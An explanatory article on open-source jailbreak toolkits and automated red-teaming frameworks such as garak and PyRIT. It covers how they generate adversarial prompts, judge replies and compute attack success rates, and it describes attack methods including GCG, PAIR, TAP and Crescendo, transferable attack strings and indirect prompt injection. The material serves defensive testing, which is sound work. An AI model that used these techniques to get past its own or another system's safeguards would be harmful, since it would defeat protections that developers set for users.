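# Open-source jailbreak toolkits and automated red-teaming frameworks

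## What the tools do and the parts they share

Open-source jailbreak toolkits and automated red-teaming frameworks are free software packages that test a language model by attacking it. A typical package sends hundreds or thousands of adversarial prompts to the model, judges each reply, and reports how often the model's safeguards failed. Well-known examples are NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, and HarmBench, from university researchers and the Center for AI Safety.

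Without safeguards, a language model will continue almost any text, so developers train commercial models to decline certain requests, and many add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what the training or the filters should prevent. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts jailbreaks into three broad kinds: scenarios and role-plays that people write by hand, requests in rare languages or encodings that safety training barely covered, and prompts that a program has optimised.

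In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) trace the term "red teaming" to warfare and cybersecurity and describe it as attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. A red teamer may type the same prompt as a criminal, but the red team works for the system's owner, or at least with the owner's interests in mind, to find weaknesses before somebody hostile does.

What counts as a weakness depends on the setting. A chatbot for pharmacology students has to discuss lethal doses, which a toy shop's chatbot should not do. For this reason, Derczynski and colleagues call the idea of an AI vulnerability nebulous and argue that an attack only makes sense relative to a policy set by the people who built the application. Someone has to write down what the model must not do before software can test for it.

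### Why people automate it

People still red team models by hand, but thorough testing takes many attempts. In its announcement of PyRIT, Microsoft (2024) explained that repeating an attack on conventional software tends to give the same result, whereas a generative system can respond differently to the same input. The model, the application code around it and any plugins it calls all add variation. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that an attack will keep failing. Testing ten kinds of harm with five attack strategies, and repeating each combination five times, means holding and reading 250 conversations for one version of one chat interface.

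That version may be replaced within the week. Derczynski and colleagues note that developers update models in public use, sometimes from one day to the next. A prompt that failed yesterday may therefore work today, or the reverse, so each update is a reason to run all 250 conversations again.

Microsoft supports its claim that automation helps with an exercise on one of its Copilot products, in which its red team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. This is the company's account of its own tool, and it measures speed without counting the weaknesses that a person would have missed. Microsoft also said that the software does not replace manual probing, which the team still needs to find blind spots. The tool shows where failures cluster, and a person then investigates them.

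### The attack loop

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, took four of these tools apart and found the same architecture in all of them. An attacker component supplies prompts, an evaluator component decides whether each reply counts as a failure, and a report collects the results. Spelled out as steps, the loop runs as follows:

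1. Choose a behaviour, meaning one harmful request that the target should refuse.
2. Produce a prompt meant to get the target to fulfil it.
3. Send the prompt to the target, which may be a bare model or a whole application.
4. Judge the reply.
5. Record the prompt, the reply and the verdict.
6. Stop, or go back to step 2 and try something else.

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels and is instructed never to give away an ending. A tester chooses one behaviour to test for, which is naming the murderer in *The Lighthouse Ledger*, an imaginary novel in which the postmistress did it. The first prompt asks for the murderer's name, and the target replies that it does not reveal endings. The judge, a keyword rule that searches the reply for the word "postmistress", returns 0, and the tool logs the prompt, the reply and the score. A simple tool then moves to the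 next prompt on its list. A more elaborate one passes the refusal to an attacker model, a second language model that writes prompts, and the attacker model writes a new prompt requesting a full plot summary. The target's summary names the postmistress in its last line, so the judge returns 1, the tool logs the attempt, and the loop ends for this behaviour.

The judge can be wrong even in this small example. If the target had replied that it could not say whether the postmistress was guilty, the keyword rule would have counted that refusal as a success.

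The developers of each tool chose their own names for these parts, which makes the documentation harder to read. The table lists the equivalent terms in garak, PyRIT and EasyJailbreak, a toolkit from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The PyRIT terms come from *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024).

| Part of the loop | garak | PyRIT | EasyJailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
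| Model or application under test | generator | target | target model |
| Supply of prompts | probe | dataset | seed |
| Changes to a prompt before sending | buff | converter | mutator |
| Judge | detector | scorer | evaluator |
| Code that runs the loop | harness | orchestrator | attack recipe |
| Record | report log, hit log | memory | report |

Much of the tools' usefulness comes from their interchangeable parts. In garak, any Python function or web interface that takes text and returns text can serve as the target, so a tester who connects a new chatbot once can run every existing probe against it. Someone who writes a better judge can also use it with other people's attacks.

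### The attack success rate

The judge's verdicts are ones and zeros, and the headline figure is their average. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give the definition in its usual form. Let *y* be a behaviour, *f* a target, and *g* an attack method that produces *N* test cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ (here *n* = *N*). Then

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*ₜ(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

where *f*ₜ(*x*ᵢ) is the target's reply to test case *i*, at a fixed length of *t* tokens (words or pieces of words), and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. If the library's tester tries eight prompts and two of them bring out the murderer's name, the attack success rate is 2/8, or 25%.

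Some evaluations count behaviours instead of test cases. If a tester tries eight prompts for each of four novels, with each novel counted as one behaviour, and five of the 32 prompts succeed across three of the novels, the success rate is 16% by test case and 75% by behaviour.

The formula also doesn't specify how many replies to draw for each prompt. Mazeika and colleagues have the target always pick its most probable next token, so each prompt gets one fixed reply and one verdict. By default, garak draws five replies to each prompt and counts all of them, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The tool's printed results show the number of replies that passed out of the total, next to the failure rate, so a line ending in 840/840 means that every reply passed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn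 that a success rate is specific to the session that produced it and may differ the next time. They suggest several runs in succession to get an approximate value.

### Stored and live attacks

The tools differ most in step 2 of the loop, producing the prompt. Brokman and colleagues distinguish attacks that draw on an existing dataset of adversarial prompts from attacks in which a language model writes the prompts during the run. The first kind are stored attacks and the second are live attacks. They differ in when the prompts are written, since a language model may also have written the stored ones.

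Stored attacks cost little to run, and a tester can replay the same ones on two models or on two versions of one model. However, they don't adapt to the target's replies. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan can make an audit brittle and covers only a limited part of what a user might type. They also expect defenders to focus on scoring well against known attacks, without much concern for unknown ones. A low success rate on a stored set could then reflect familiarity with the set. A live attack can build on the target's latest reply, but the tester has to pay for a second model and can't repeat the test exactly, because the attacker model may write different prompts on the next run.

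Many tools offer both stored and live probes. The first packaged version of garak already combined stored probes with a prototype live one. Derczynski (2023, *garak, an llm vulnerability scanner*) built the live probe by training the small model GPT-2 on earlier attempts that had drawn toxic replies. NVIDIA now describes the tool's probes as "static, dynamic, and adaptive". The garak developers call a probe adaptive if it reacts to the target's replies, but in research on defences, an adaptive attack is one designed against the specific defence being evaluated, which is a much harder test.

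### Six algorithms that recur

A few published algorithms turn up in one tool after another. PyRIT's developers list GCG, PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer and Crescendo among the attacks it supports, and EasyJailbreak has the first four of these plus AutoDAN. Each is a way of searching through possible prompts:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is a greedy search over the tokens of a string, with the model's own gradients as the guide.
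- GPTFuzzer, from *GPTFUZZER* (2023), applies fuzzing, a software-testing method that makes many variations on a set of inputs, to jailbreak templates that people wrote.
- AutoDAN, from *AutoDAN* (2023), uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters a population of prompts over many generations and keeps the fittest.
- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, has an attacker model revise a candidate prompt again and again in light of the target's replies.
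- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR's single chain of revisions into a branching tree and cuts off the unpromising branches, as *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) explains.
- Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) presented in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, spreads the attack over several turns of a conversation and approaches its goal gradually.

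In practice, the tools differ in the access they need and in how much time or how many queries they take. GCG computes gradients, which requires the model's weights, so it cannot run directly against a model available only through a web interface. It is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a high-end A100 chip to produce one test case against a model with 7 billion parameters. PAIR only needs to send prompts and read replies, and Chao and colleagues report that it often succeeds in fewer than twenty queries. GPTFuzzer needs so many more that its developers mention the risk of the target's operator blocking them.

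GCG needs access to a model's weights to compute an attack string, but the string can also work on models whose weights are private. In 2023, GCG's developers computed a string on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and found that it also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A string that took a lot of compute to find can therefore be stored and reused against other models. In garak, users can replay such strings or compute new ones.

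### Scanners, orchestration frameworks and harnesses

People use these tools to answer different questions, so the word "scanner" is more helpful if it refers to only some of them. Brokman and colleagues call them all scanners for convenience.

A scanner runs a ready-made set of attacks and reports which succeeded. With garak, for example, the user names a target and the program tries every active probe by default. A scanner suits someone who wants to know whether familiar attacks work on a particular system, even if they have no background in machine learning.

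An orchestration framework is a library of parts that a red team uses to script its own attacks. PyRIT is the main example. Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe attacks ranging from sending an altered prompt to having half a dozen models write and refine an attack over many turns. The user decides what to attack and how, and mostly gets conversations to read rather than a finished report.

Research harnesses such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench keep test conditions fixed so that success rates can be compared across attacks and models. Mazeika and colleagues used this approach to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, which overlapped too little for anyone to rank the methods.

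Many tools fit more than one category. EasyJailbreak is a set of components, like PyRIT, but Zhou and colleagues also used it as a harness to compare 11 attacks on 10 models.

### Where the tools came from

Researchers first released much of the attack code, including GCG's, alongside papers. This code usually did little more than produce the paper's results. Derczynski and colleagues found that many published attacks needed "significant modification" before they would run in a general setting. When there was no code, a red team had to rebuild the attack from the text, which Zhou and colleagues call time-consuming and error-prone. Both groups give such problems as their reason for building a shared tool.

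The design of the shared tools draws a good deal on older security software. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a network scanner from 1997 that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses the responses. They also compare garak's collection of probes to Metasploit, a public framework to which contributors add working exploits for newly discovered flaws, and which is open to attackers as well as defenders. Results are harder to judge in garak than in Nmap. It is fairly easy to tell whether a machine has answered on a given port, but Derczynski and colleagues call detecting a language model's failures a severely challenging open problem.

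Attack tools for machine learning existed before chatbots. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox collected attacks on image classifiers and similar systems, and TextAttack did the same for text. In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a command-line program that added a common automation layer over both, with workflows and terminology familiar to Metasploit users. It had started as a set of scripts, each for attacking one model. In the release announcement, Microsoft reported a survey of 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

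Counterfit did not work well on generative models, and Microsoft's red team went back to writing one-off scripts when it began testing such models in 2022. Those scripts grew into PyRIT, which the company released on 22 February 2024. garak had been public since June 2023. HarmBench also appeared in February 2024, and EasyJailbreak followed in March.

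## Scanning a model with a library of stored attacks

NVIDIA's garak combines a library of attacks, many of them stored, with the code to run them and judge the replies. NVIDIA counts more than 190 probes in the current release. Besides jailbreaks, the probes test for leaks of training data, agreement with false statements, and recommendations of software packages that don't exist. An invented package name is a security problem because a criminal can publish malicious code under that name, and programmers who follow the recommendation will install it. Derczynski and colleagues say many companies have built products on garak.

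### The parts of the scanner

In garak, a generator is the connection to the target. It handles logins, loading and dropped connections, so the rest of the program only has to send a prompt and receive the reply. The package includes generators for the main hosted services and for models on the tester's own machine. For any other web interface, the tester writes a short file describing it.

A probe is designed to elicit one kind of failure, and it specifies which prompts to send and how often. One of garak's probes holds 666 jailbreak prompts from online communities. Each probe also has metadata, which garak's *Writing a Probe* page lists as a goal, category tags, a flag for inclusion in default scans, and a reference for the attack. The developers prefer an academic paper as the reference, then a blog post, then a social media post.

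Buffs are optional components that change a prompt after it leaves the probe, for example by paraphrasing, translating, encoding or lowercasing it. One buff can return several versions of each prompt, which multiplies the size of the run. Buffs also make a stored library a little less predictable, since a filter that matches known prompts word for word may miss a paraphrase.

A detector checks whether each attack worked. Some detectors search the reply for a phrase that the model would print only if the attack had succeeded. The detector for invented packages looks up each package name the model recommends in a public index such as PyPI, and detectors for toxicity use trained classifiers. Derczynski and colleagues compare the keyword detectors to the signatures in antivirus software, which catch a known problem but miss variations on it.

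A harness joins these parts. The default harness, probewise, runs each probe with the detectors that the probe's developer recommended. The alternative in garak's *Managing it* guide, pxd, runs every selected probe with every selected detector. This could catch a toxic reply to a probe designed to test for something else, but it also gives the tester many more verdicts to check.

### One run from configuration to report

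Suppose the public library with the detective-novel chatbot wants to scan it before readers get access. The tester enters the address of the chatbot's web interface and selects three probes, because running all the active ones would take much longer. The tester keeps the default of five replies per prompt, which NVIDIA still gave as ten in December 2024. These are the invented results, where a hit is a reply that the detector judged to be a failure:

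| Probe | Prompts | Replies | Hits | Failure rate | Prompts with at least one hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 40 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 12 (30%) |
| Encoded requests | 60 | 300 | 9 | 3% | 9 (15%) |
| False statements | 20 | 100 | 45 | 45% | 9 (45%) |

The three probes together produced 78 hits in 600 replies, or 13%. That average means little because it depends on how many prompts each probe happens to contain.

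During the run, garak writes a report log in JSONL, a text format with one record per line. Garak's *Reporting* page describes the records. Each attempt, meaning one prompt with its replies, has a status of 0 before the prompt is sent, 1 once the replies arrive and 2 after the detector has judged them. Garak logs each attempt at status 1 and again at status 2, so the library's 120 prompts produce at least 240 lines. It also adds a line of totals after each pair of probe and detector. If a total looks odd, the tester can check the replies behind it.

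A second file, the hit log, contains only the failures. In the library's case it has 78 entries, each with the prompt, the reply, the probe's goal and the name of the detector. Derczynski and colleagues got 11,426 entries when they scanned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and these varied widely in seriousness. In one, the model denied that 7253 is a prime number and gave 19 and 383 among its divisors, although their product is 7277. In another, it claimed that radon, a radioactive gas, is good for the bones. Other entries contained ethnic slurs or help with malware. All of these have a score of 1, so a person has to decide which ones matter for the application.

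The last column of the table corresponds to a newer figure in garak's reports, hit@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of *k* replies to a prompt is a hit. The developers introduced it because an attacker can keep retrying. A jailbreak that works on one reply in five is a working jailbreak, they argue, although the ordinary rate records only 20%. For a prompt with *n* replies and *c* hits, the estimate is

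hit@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The program then averages over the prompts. If each of the 12 successful role-play prompts has two hits in five replies, hit@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 for each of them and 21% for the whole probe. At five replies it reaches 30%. For the encoded requests, retrying raises the figure from 3% to 15%, because the nine hits came from nine different prompts. It makes no difference to the false statements, where nine prompts failed every time and eleven never did.

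By default, garak also prints a 95% confidence interval for each rate based on at least 30 replies. It uses the bootstrap, which resamples the results many times and measures how much the rate varies. For the role-play probe, the interval would run from about 7.5% to 16.5%. The calculation accounts for a detector's error rates if the developers have measured them, and otherwise assumes the detector makes no errors. The interval doesn't measure how the chatbot would do on forty other role-play prompts.

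### Grouping the results

At the end of a scan, garak produces an HTML report in which the user can group probes by module, garak's term for a family of related probes, or by an outside taxonomy. Two common choices are the Top 10 for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, and the categories of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open archive of AI failures. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, version 0.9.0.10 introduced both automatic HTML reports and this grouping.

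The choice of taxonomy affects the headline result because the taxonomies group the probes differently. For example, in garak's documentation, the live toxicity probe has a tag for AVID's ethics category but no OWASP tag. If a chatbot fails this probe badly and does well on the others, a report grouped by AVID shows a poor result under ethics, while a report grouped by OWASP has no category for the failure. Some probes have two OWASP tags each, so one weakness can count against two categories.

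Each result also gets a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and a group takes the lowest grade among its members so that a bad result isn't averaged away. This makes the headline score even more sensitive to the grouping. If a category has ten probes at grade 5 and one at grade 2, the category gets a 2. If a different taxonomy puts the grade-2 probe in another category, the remaining ten get a 5. Derczynski and colleagues advise choosing a taxonomy that fits the target's context, and it makes sense to choose it before seeing the results.

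### Scores relative to other models

The library's tester may still wonder whether a failure rate of 12% is good or bad. To answer this, garak compares the target's pass rate (100% minus the failure rate) with those of a reference group of recent models. On garak's *Calibration* page, the developers say that they choose models of several sizes, with no more than two from any provider, and prefer models with open weights because these are the easiest to survey. The comparison gives a Z-score:

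Z = (*p* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *p* is the target's pass rate, *μ* is the group's average on the same probe and detector, and *σ* is the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the models spread around that average. A score of 0 is average and a positive score is better than average. If the reference models pass the role-play probe 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the library's chatbot passes 88% and has a Z-score of +1.5. The developers would call that much better than average, yet one reply in eight or so is still a failure. The reverse can happen too. A target that passes 96% of the time looks poor if the others pass 99% and hardly vary.

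The Z-score is therefore useful for choosing between models, but it does not show whether a model is safe enough to deploy. It is also more informative about open models than about the leading commercial ones because of how the developers choose models for the reference group.

Users who want a single score for the whole scan can have garak calculate one. Each pair of probe and detector has two grades, one for its pass rate and one for its Z-score, and the program keeps the lower one. It then groups the pairs into tiers by the importance of the probe and uses only the top two tiers. It averages the grades in each tier with a harmonic mean, which gives low grades more weight than an ordinary average does. It then averages the two tier means, giving the first twice the weight of the second. With grades of 5, 4 and 2 in the first tier and two 4s in the second, the tier means are about 3.2 and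 4.0, and the final score is about 3.4.

On garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page, the developers say that relying on this score instead of the report is a security risk, "without exceptions". They also say that no garak score is stable over time. Scanning the same target with a newer version will most likely give a worse score, so they only allow comparisons within one version and configuration. The program prints a checksum to help users avoid comparing mismatched runs.

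### Recent versions and support for agents

Version 0.17.0 came out on 9 September 2026, and 0.18.0 followed by early December. Some features are hard to date, but AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, says version 0.14.1 added the confidence intervals and a connection for applications that keep a channel open during a conversation.

In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues described a tool that had only English probes and did not cover problems in the wider system, such as code execution and weak access controls. The current release is somewhat broader. NVIDIA says it can test whole applications, including their filters and tools, as well as models on their own. It has probe modules for agents (models that act through tools), for images and audio, and for attacks in which the model's output harms the software that receives it. However, a default scan still mostly reports verdicts on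 text.

### An attacker model trained on old conversations

The live probe atkgen has been part of garak from the start, and its toxicity version tries to provoke the target into saying something toxic. Derczynski and colleagues trained its attacker model on a public Anthropic dataset of conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies out of a chatbot. They kept the conversations in which a toxicity classifier flagged the chatbot's replies. From these they extracted pairs of a chatbot message and the person's next message, leaving out the toxic replies because the attacker model only had to learn the human side. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a model from 2019, to produce the person's message when given the chatbot's.

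In a scan, the attacker model opens the conversation and writes each new message based only on the target's latest reply, for up to five messages from each side. The same classifier that selected the attacker's training data then judges the target's replies. This gives the attacker and the judge the same definition of toxicity, but if the classifier can't recognise some kind of toxic reply, the attacker had no examples of how to provoke it, and the scan won't count it.

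The probe drew toxic replies from all seven models that Derczynski and colleagues report on. The rate was highest for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta, at 26.7% of replies. It was 17.0% for GPT-2, 10.5% for GPT-3, 5.7% for an uncensored version of Wizard, 3.8% for Vicuna, 2.9% for GPT-4 and 1.0% for GPT-3.5. The researchers could not get full results for Cohere's model because the company's interface rejected the attacker's messages as too toxic.

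These numbers come from small samples. The paper's text gives ten conversations per model, but the caption of its results table gives twenty, which would make 50 or 100 replies. Most of the percentages fit a total of about 105. If so, GPT-3.5 gave one toxic reply and GPT-4 gave three, too few to rank the two models. The results also include no ordinary conversations for comparison, so it is unclear how much of OPT's 26.7% the attacker model caused.

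Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that many targets may already have been trained not to answer the probe's provocations, since developers have used the Anthropic dataset widely, including to stop models from giving toxic replies. Their remedy is to retrain the attacker model on the hit logs of later scans. The current garak documentation still lists a GPT-2 attacker, which runs in default scans. A newer probe, GOAT, uses a more recent language model to conduct the attack over several turns, but the documentation marks it as inactive, so a user has to select it by name.

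### Regression checks and determined attackers

A common view is that stored attacks are good for regression checks, which test whether an update has broken something that used to work, but reveal little about a determined attacker. The case for regression checks is fairly strong. If the library replaces the model behind its chatbot and repeats the scan, the prompts stay the same, so a jump from 24 role-play hits to 70 almost certainly comes from the new model. A rise from 24 to 30 could easily be chance, because replies vary from run to run. The logs also show which prompts changed from pass to fail.

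The comparison works only if the tester keeps the old version of garak, which lacks the newer attacks. Even a small change between versions can affect the scores. When the default number of replies per prompt fell from ten to five, each prompt had fewer chances to produce at least one failure. A sensible tester would run the old version for comparison and the new one for coverage, and keep the two sets of scores separate.

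Newer models do not always resist old attacks better, which is another reason to repeat the attacks. In an early example that NVIDIA still includes in its introduction to the tool, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded attacks than text-babbage-001, an older and weaker GPT-3 model. This is probably because a hidden request only works if the model can decode it, and the older model was too limited to do so.

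A high score may not show that a model can resist determined attackers, because developers can train on the prompts. Anyone can download garak and read them, and they may end up in a model's training data by accident if they appear on enough web pages. Derczynski and colleagues call this dataset rot. As developers fix the problems that a public set of prompts exposes, scores on the set improve, but less of the set resembles real attacks. Eventually a model may score well on a set that reflects only a tiny part of what it will face.

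They argue this by analogy with overused image datasets and do not measure it for garak's own probes. A direct test would compare a model's failure rate on the public prompts with its rate on new prompts of the same kind. The conclusion about determined attackers doesn't depend on anyone having trained on the prompts, because a stored attack stays the same after a refusal, whereas a person would try something else. The hit@k figure only partly makes up for this, since it covers an attacker who sends the same prompt repeatedly.

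Good and bad results from stored attacks therefore deserve different weight. If a public prompt works on the library's chatbot, any reader who finds it online can probably use it too, and the library has learned something important with little effort. If all the public prompts fail, the chatbot is protected against people who copy and paste them, but someone who spends an afternoon trying to break it may well succeed.

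### Discovery and benchmarking

Derczynski and colleagues did not intend garak to rank models. They call it pointless to treat the results as a benchmark, since each user configures the scan differently and the results should differ between contexts. They argue that benchmarks suit people who already know which weaknesses they are looking for and how to trigger them, while a red team supplies an outside view. They imagine a grid with attack strategies along one side and possible vulnerabilities along the other. A scan shows where on the grid a model tends to fail, and people then investigate and decide on a policy.

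This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but a tester using stored attacks can only discover that a known attack works on a particular target, which the people who built the target often don't know. New kinds of attack have to come from live probes or from a person reading the logs. The developers warn against ranking, but the current tool makes it easier than it was in 2024 by providing Z-scores and a single overall number. NVIDIA also packages garak for NeMo Evaluator, its product for standardised model evaluations.

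A recent garak feature, context-aware scanning, is closer to the original grid. It separates an attack's technique from its intent, meaning the behaviour the attack should bring out. A tester can then try one technique on many behaviours, and the report shows the results as a table of techniques against intents. The developers also want to record what the target does when nobody attacks it. If the library's chatbot gives away endings in 30% of replies to plain requests and 35% of replies to role-play requests, the role-play adds five points at most, and the library's main problem is that the chatbot ignores its instructions. An ordinary scan would report only the 35%. On garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* page, the developers call the feature experimental and incomplete as of July 2026, and they do not yet have tests for all the behaviours on their list.

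## Scripting conversations between an attacker model and a target

With garak's stored probes, a tester sends a prompt and records the reply. Microsoft's PyRIT can do this too, but it also lets a red team script a whole conversation, in which an attacker model reads each of the target's replies and writes the next message. The tester chooses the models, the objective and the stopping rule, and PyRIT runs the exchange.

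### The six components

The 2024 design has six kinds of component, most of which kept their names in version 1.x.

| Component in 2024 | What it receives | What it returns | Name in version 1.x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | A request for prompts, with values for any blanks in a template | Prompts, templates or objectives | Seed dataset |
| Orchestrator | An objective and the other components to use | A conversation and its outcome | Attack |
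| Converter | A prompt | The same prompt in a changed form | Converter |
| Target | A prompt | A reply | Target |
| Scorer | A reply, and usually the objective | A verdict, often with a reason | Scorer |
| Memory | Every message and score | The history, on request | Memory |

The orchestrator coordinates the other components. In the simplest case, it takes a prompt from a dataset, runs it through any converters, sends it to the target and passes the reply to a scorer. Microsoft compares the components to Lego bricks because a tester can swap any of them or leave one out.

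Besides rewording a prompt, converters can change its format. Microsoft's examples include turning text into a Word document and laying it over an image, and a tester can chain several converters together. Targets can also be systems other than language models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read later. To simulate one, the tester can use two targets, first a storage account that receives the document and then the application that opens it. Since converters and scorers can call models of their own, one attack may involve four or more models.

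Memory stores each message as a record. Microsoft's *Memory Data Types* lists the record's fields, including the conversation the message belongs to, its place in that conversation, and its original text. Microsoft's database reference also lists the converted text, the converters that produced it, and any error, such as a blocked message.

Keeping both versions of the text helps the tester reproduce and understand failures. Suppose the public library's tester writes a question about a novel in English and a converter translates it into Welsh. The target receives only the Welsh. If the target gives away the ending, the tester needs the Welsh text to reproduce the failure, because a translation model may word the question differently the second time. The English text records the original question and links all its versions, so the tester can check whether the target fails on the question itself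 or only on its translation.

Running the attack also requires memory, because when the target is a language model, PyRIT has to look up the earlier messages to construct the next one properly.

### What changed in version 1.x

PyRIT's orchestrator changed the most. Microsoft's documentation still used that word in early 2025 but had switched to "attack" by May 2026. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 to 4 September. Version 1.0.0 renamed strategies as techniques and the PromptConverter class as Converter. It also removed the old interfaces and introduced a new data model for memory, so a team with older scripts and saved results has to migrate both. By early December, PyRIT's package page listed version 1.2.1.

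Microsoft's *Attack Techniques* divides the current vocabulary into three layers. An attack is an algorithm, such as TAP. A technique is an attack with its settings and starting material filled in, saved under a name. A scenario runs a set of techniques against a set of objectives, which come from a separate dataset. By default, a scenario combines every technique with every objective, so five techniques and 40 objectives produce 200 attack runs. garak's developers are separating technique from intent in much the same way.

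In June 2026, shortly before version 1.0, the standard catalogue contained eleven techniques, ten of which used an attacker model. Four have "crescendo" in their names but send the target a single prompt on top of prepared material, whereas the full Crescendo attack adapts over several live turns. A result labelled only "Crescendo" could therefore refer to either.

PyRIT has also become easier to use without writing code. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes a command-line scanner as now the primary way to run an assessment. The scanner runs ready-made scenarios, much as garak runs its probes. The package also includes CoPyRIT, a graphical interface for people who attack by hand, and Microsoft (2025) built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for AI applications. PyRIT is still an orchestration framework underneath, but a new user may only ever use the scanner.

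PyRIT is less suited to testing agents. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, points out that PyRIT does not natively model an agent's state, permissions or tool calls. A script can tell a model that it now has administrator rights, but those rights exist only in the conversation. The test shows how the model responds to the claim, but access controls might still stop a real agent. Some of the assessment was already dated when it came out. It refers to orchestrators and says that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns, although Microsoft's documentation from the same month lists the eleven techniques.

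### A multi-turn attack as a loop

PyRIT's simplest multi-turn attack is called RedTeamingAttack. The pseudocode below follows the steps in Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*:

```
feedback = none
for turn = 1 to max_turns:
    message = attacker(objective, conversation, feedback)
    sent    = converters(message)
    reply   = target(sent)
    save message, sent and reply in memory
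    if the target blocked the message:
        feedback = "blocked, rewrite it"
        go to the next turn
    achieved, reason = scorer(reply, objective)
    if achieved:
        stop and report success
    feedback = reason
stop and report failure
```

The default limit is ten turns. The scorer's verdict determines whether the loop continues, and the reason it gives helps the attacker model write the next message. If the target replies with an image, that reason is the only text feedback the attacker model gets.

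Suppose the objective is to make the library's chatbot name the murderer in *The Lighthouse Ledger*. The attacker model first asks which characters a reader should watch. The chatbot lists four, including the postmistress, and the scorer returns false because the reply doesn't identify a culprit. The attacker model then asks where each of them lives at the end of the book. The chatbot replies that three are still in the village and the postmistress is in prison. The scorer returns true, and the attack ends on turn two.

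The scorer here needs to be one that assesses the meaning of the reply, because the keyword rule from the library's first test would have counted turn one as a success, even though the chatbot had only mentioned the postmistress as a character.

Other multi-turn attacks alter this loop. In Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, Crescendo responds to a refusal by removing the failed exchange from the attacker model's history and trying a different approach, up to a set number of times. Some attacks use no attacker model and send a fixed sequence of messages, so they are stored attacks spread over several turns.

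### Where the loop breaks

An attacker model may refuse to write the attack, since most commercial models have had safety training. Microsoft therefore recommends using one without content moderation, and its examples use a version of GPT-4o that the configuration labels "unsafe". Teams outside Microsoft may have to use a less capable open model. If the script doesn't check for refusals, it will send the attacker model's refusal to the target as though it were an attack. The target will probably give a harmless reply, and the run will count as a failed attack. A low success rate can therefore result from the attacker model's safeguards rather than the target's.

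Scorer errors do more damage in a conversation than in a scan of stored prompts. If the scorer wrongly reports a success, the attack stops before it can find a real one. If the scorer misses a success, the attacker model is told that a working approach failed and may abandon it.

One of Microsoft's own examples looks like a false positive. The objective was step-by-step instructions for picking a lock, and the scorer gave the target's second reply the maximum score of 1.0, against a threshold of 0.8. Yet much of that reply describes tools and their history, with little that a reader could follow as steps. In another example, the same model is used as the target and to score the target's replies. The consultancy Rubinlake cites Microsoft's warning that model-based scoring can produce false positives, and for that reason advises against letting a PyRIT result automatically block a software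 release.

A conversation can also drift away from its objective. In the example where the target scores its own replies, the attacker model was supposed to get instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. It opened with a question about drinks, and the target gave a margarita recipe. On the second turn the attacker model asked directly for the Molotov cocktail instructions, the target refused, and PyRIT reported failure.

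Microsoft limited the example to two turns so that it would run quickly. The reported failure therefore means only that this attacker model didn't succeed in two turns, one of which it used on the margarita. A failure after ten or fifty turns would also apply only to that limit, so a result is hard to interpret unless the tester states the limit.

Longer conversations soon become expensive because each turn normally takes three model calls, one each for the attacker, the target and the scorer. A ten-turn attack therefore takes 30 calls, and five attempts at each of 200 objectives can take 30,000. Microsoft's two-turn lock-picking example took 55 seconds, and at that pace 200 ten-turn attacks run one after another would take about 15 hours.

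The tester can save money by scoring only the last turn, which reduces the 30 calls to 21. However, Microsoft notes that the attack then always runs to its full length. An attack that would have succeeded on turn three, after nine calls, now takes 21. The scorer may also miss an earlier success if the target's last reply is harmless.

### Two demonstrations

In their 2024 paper, PyRIT's developers had it play Gandalf, a public game from the security company Lakera in which the player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The defences become stronger at each level. The game suits the loop well because its objective fits in one sentence and the attacker model can build on whatever the chatbot gives away. PyRIT solved levels 1 to 4.

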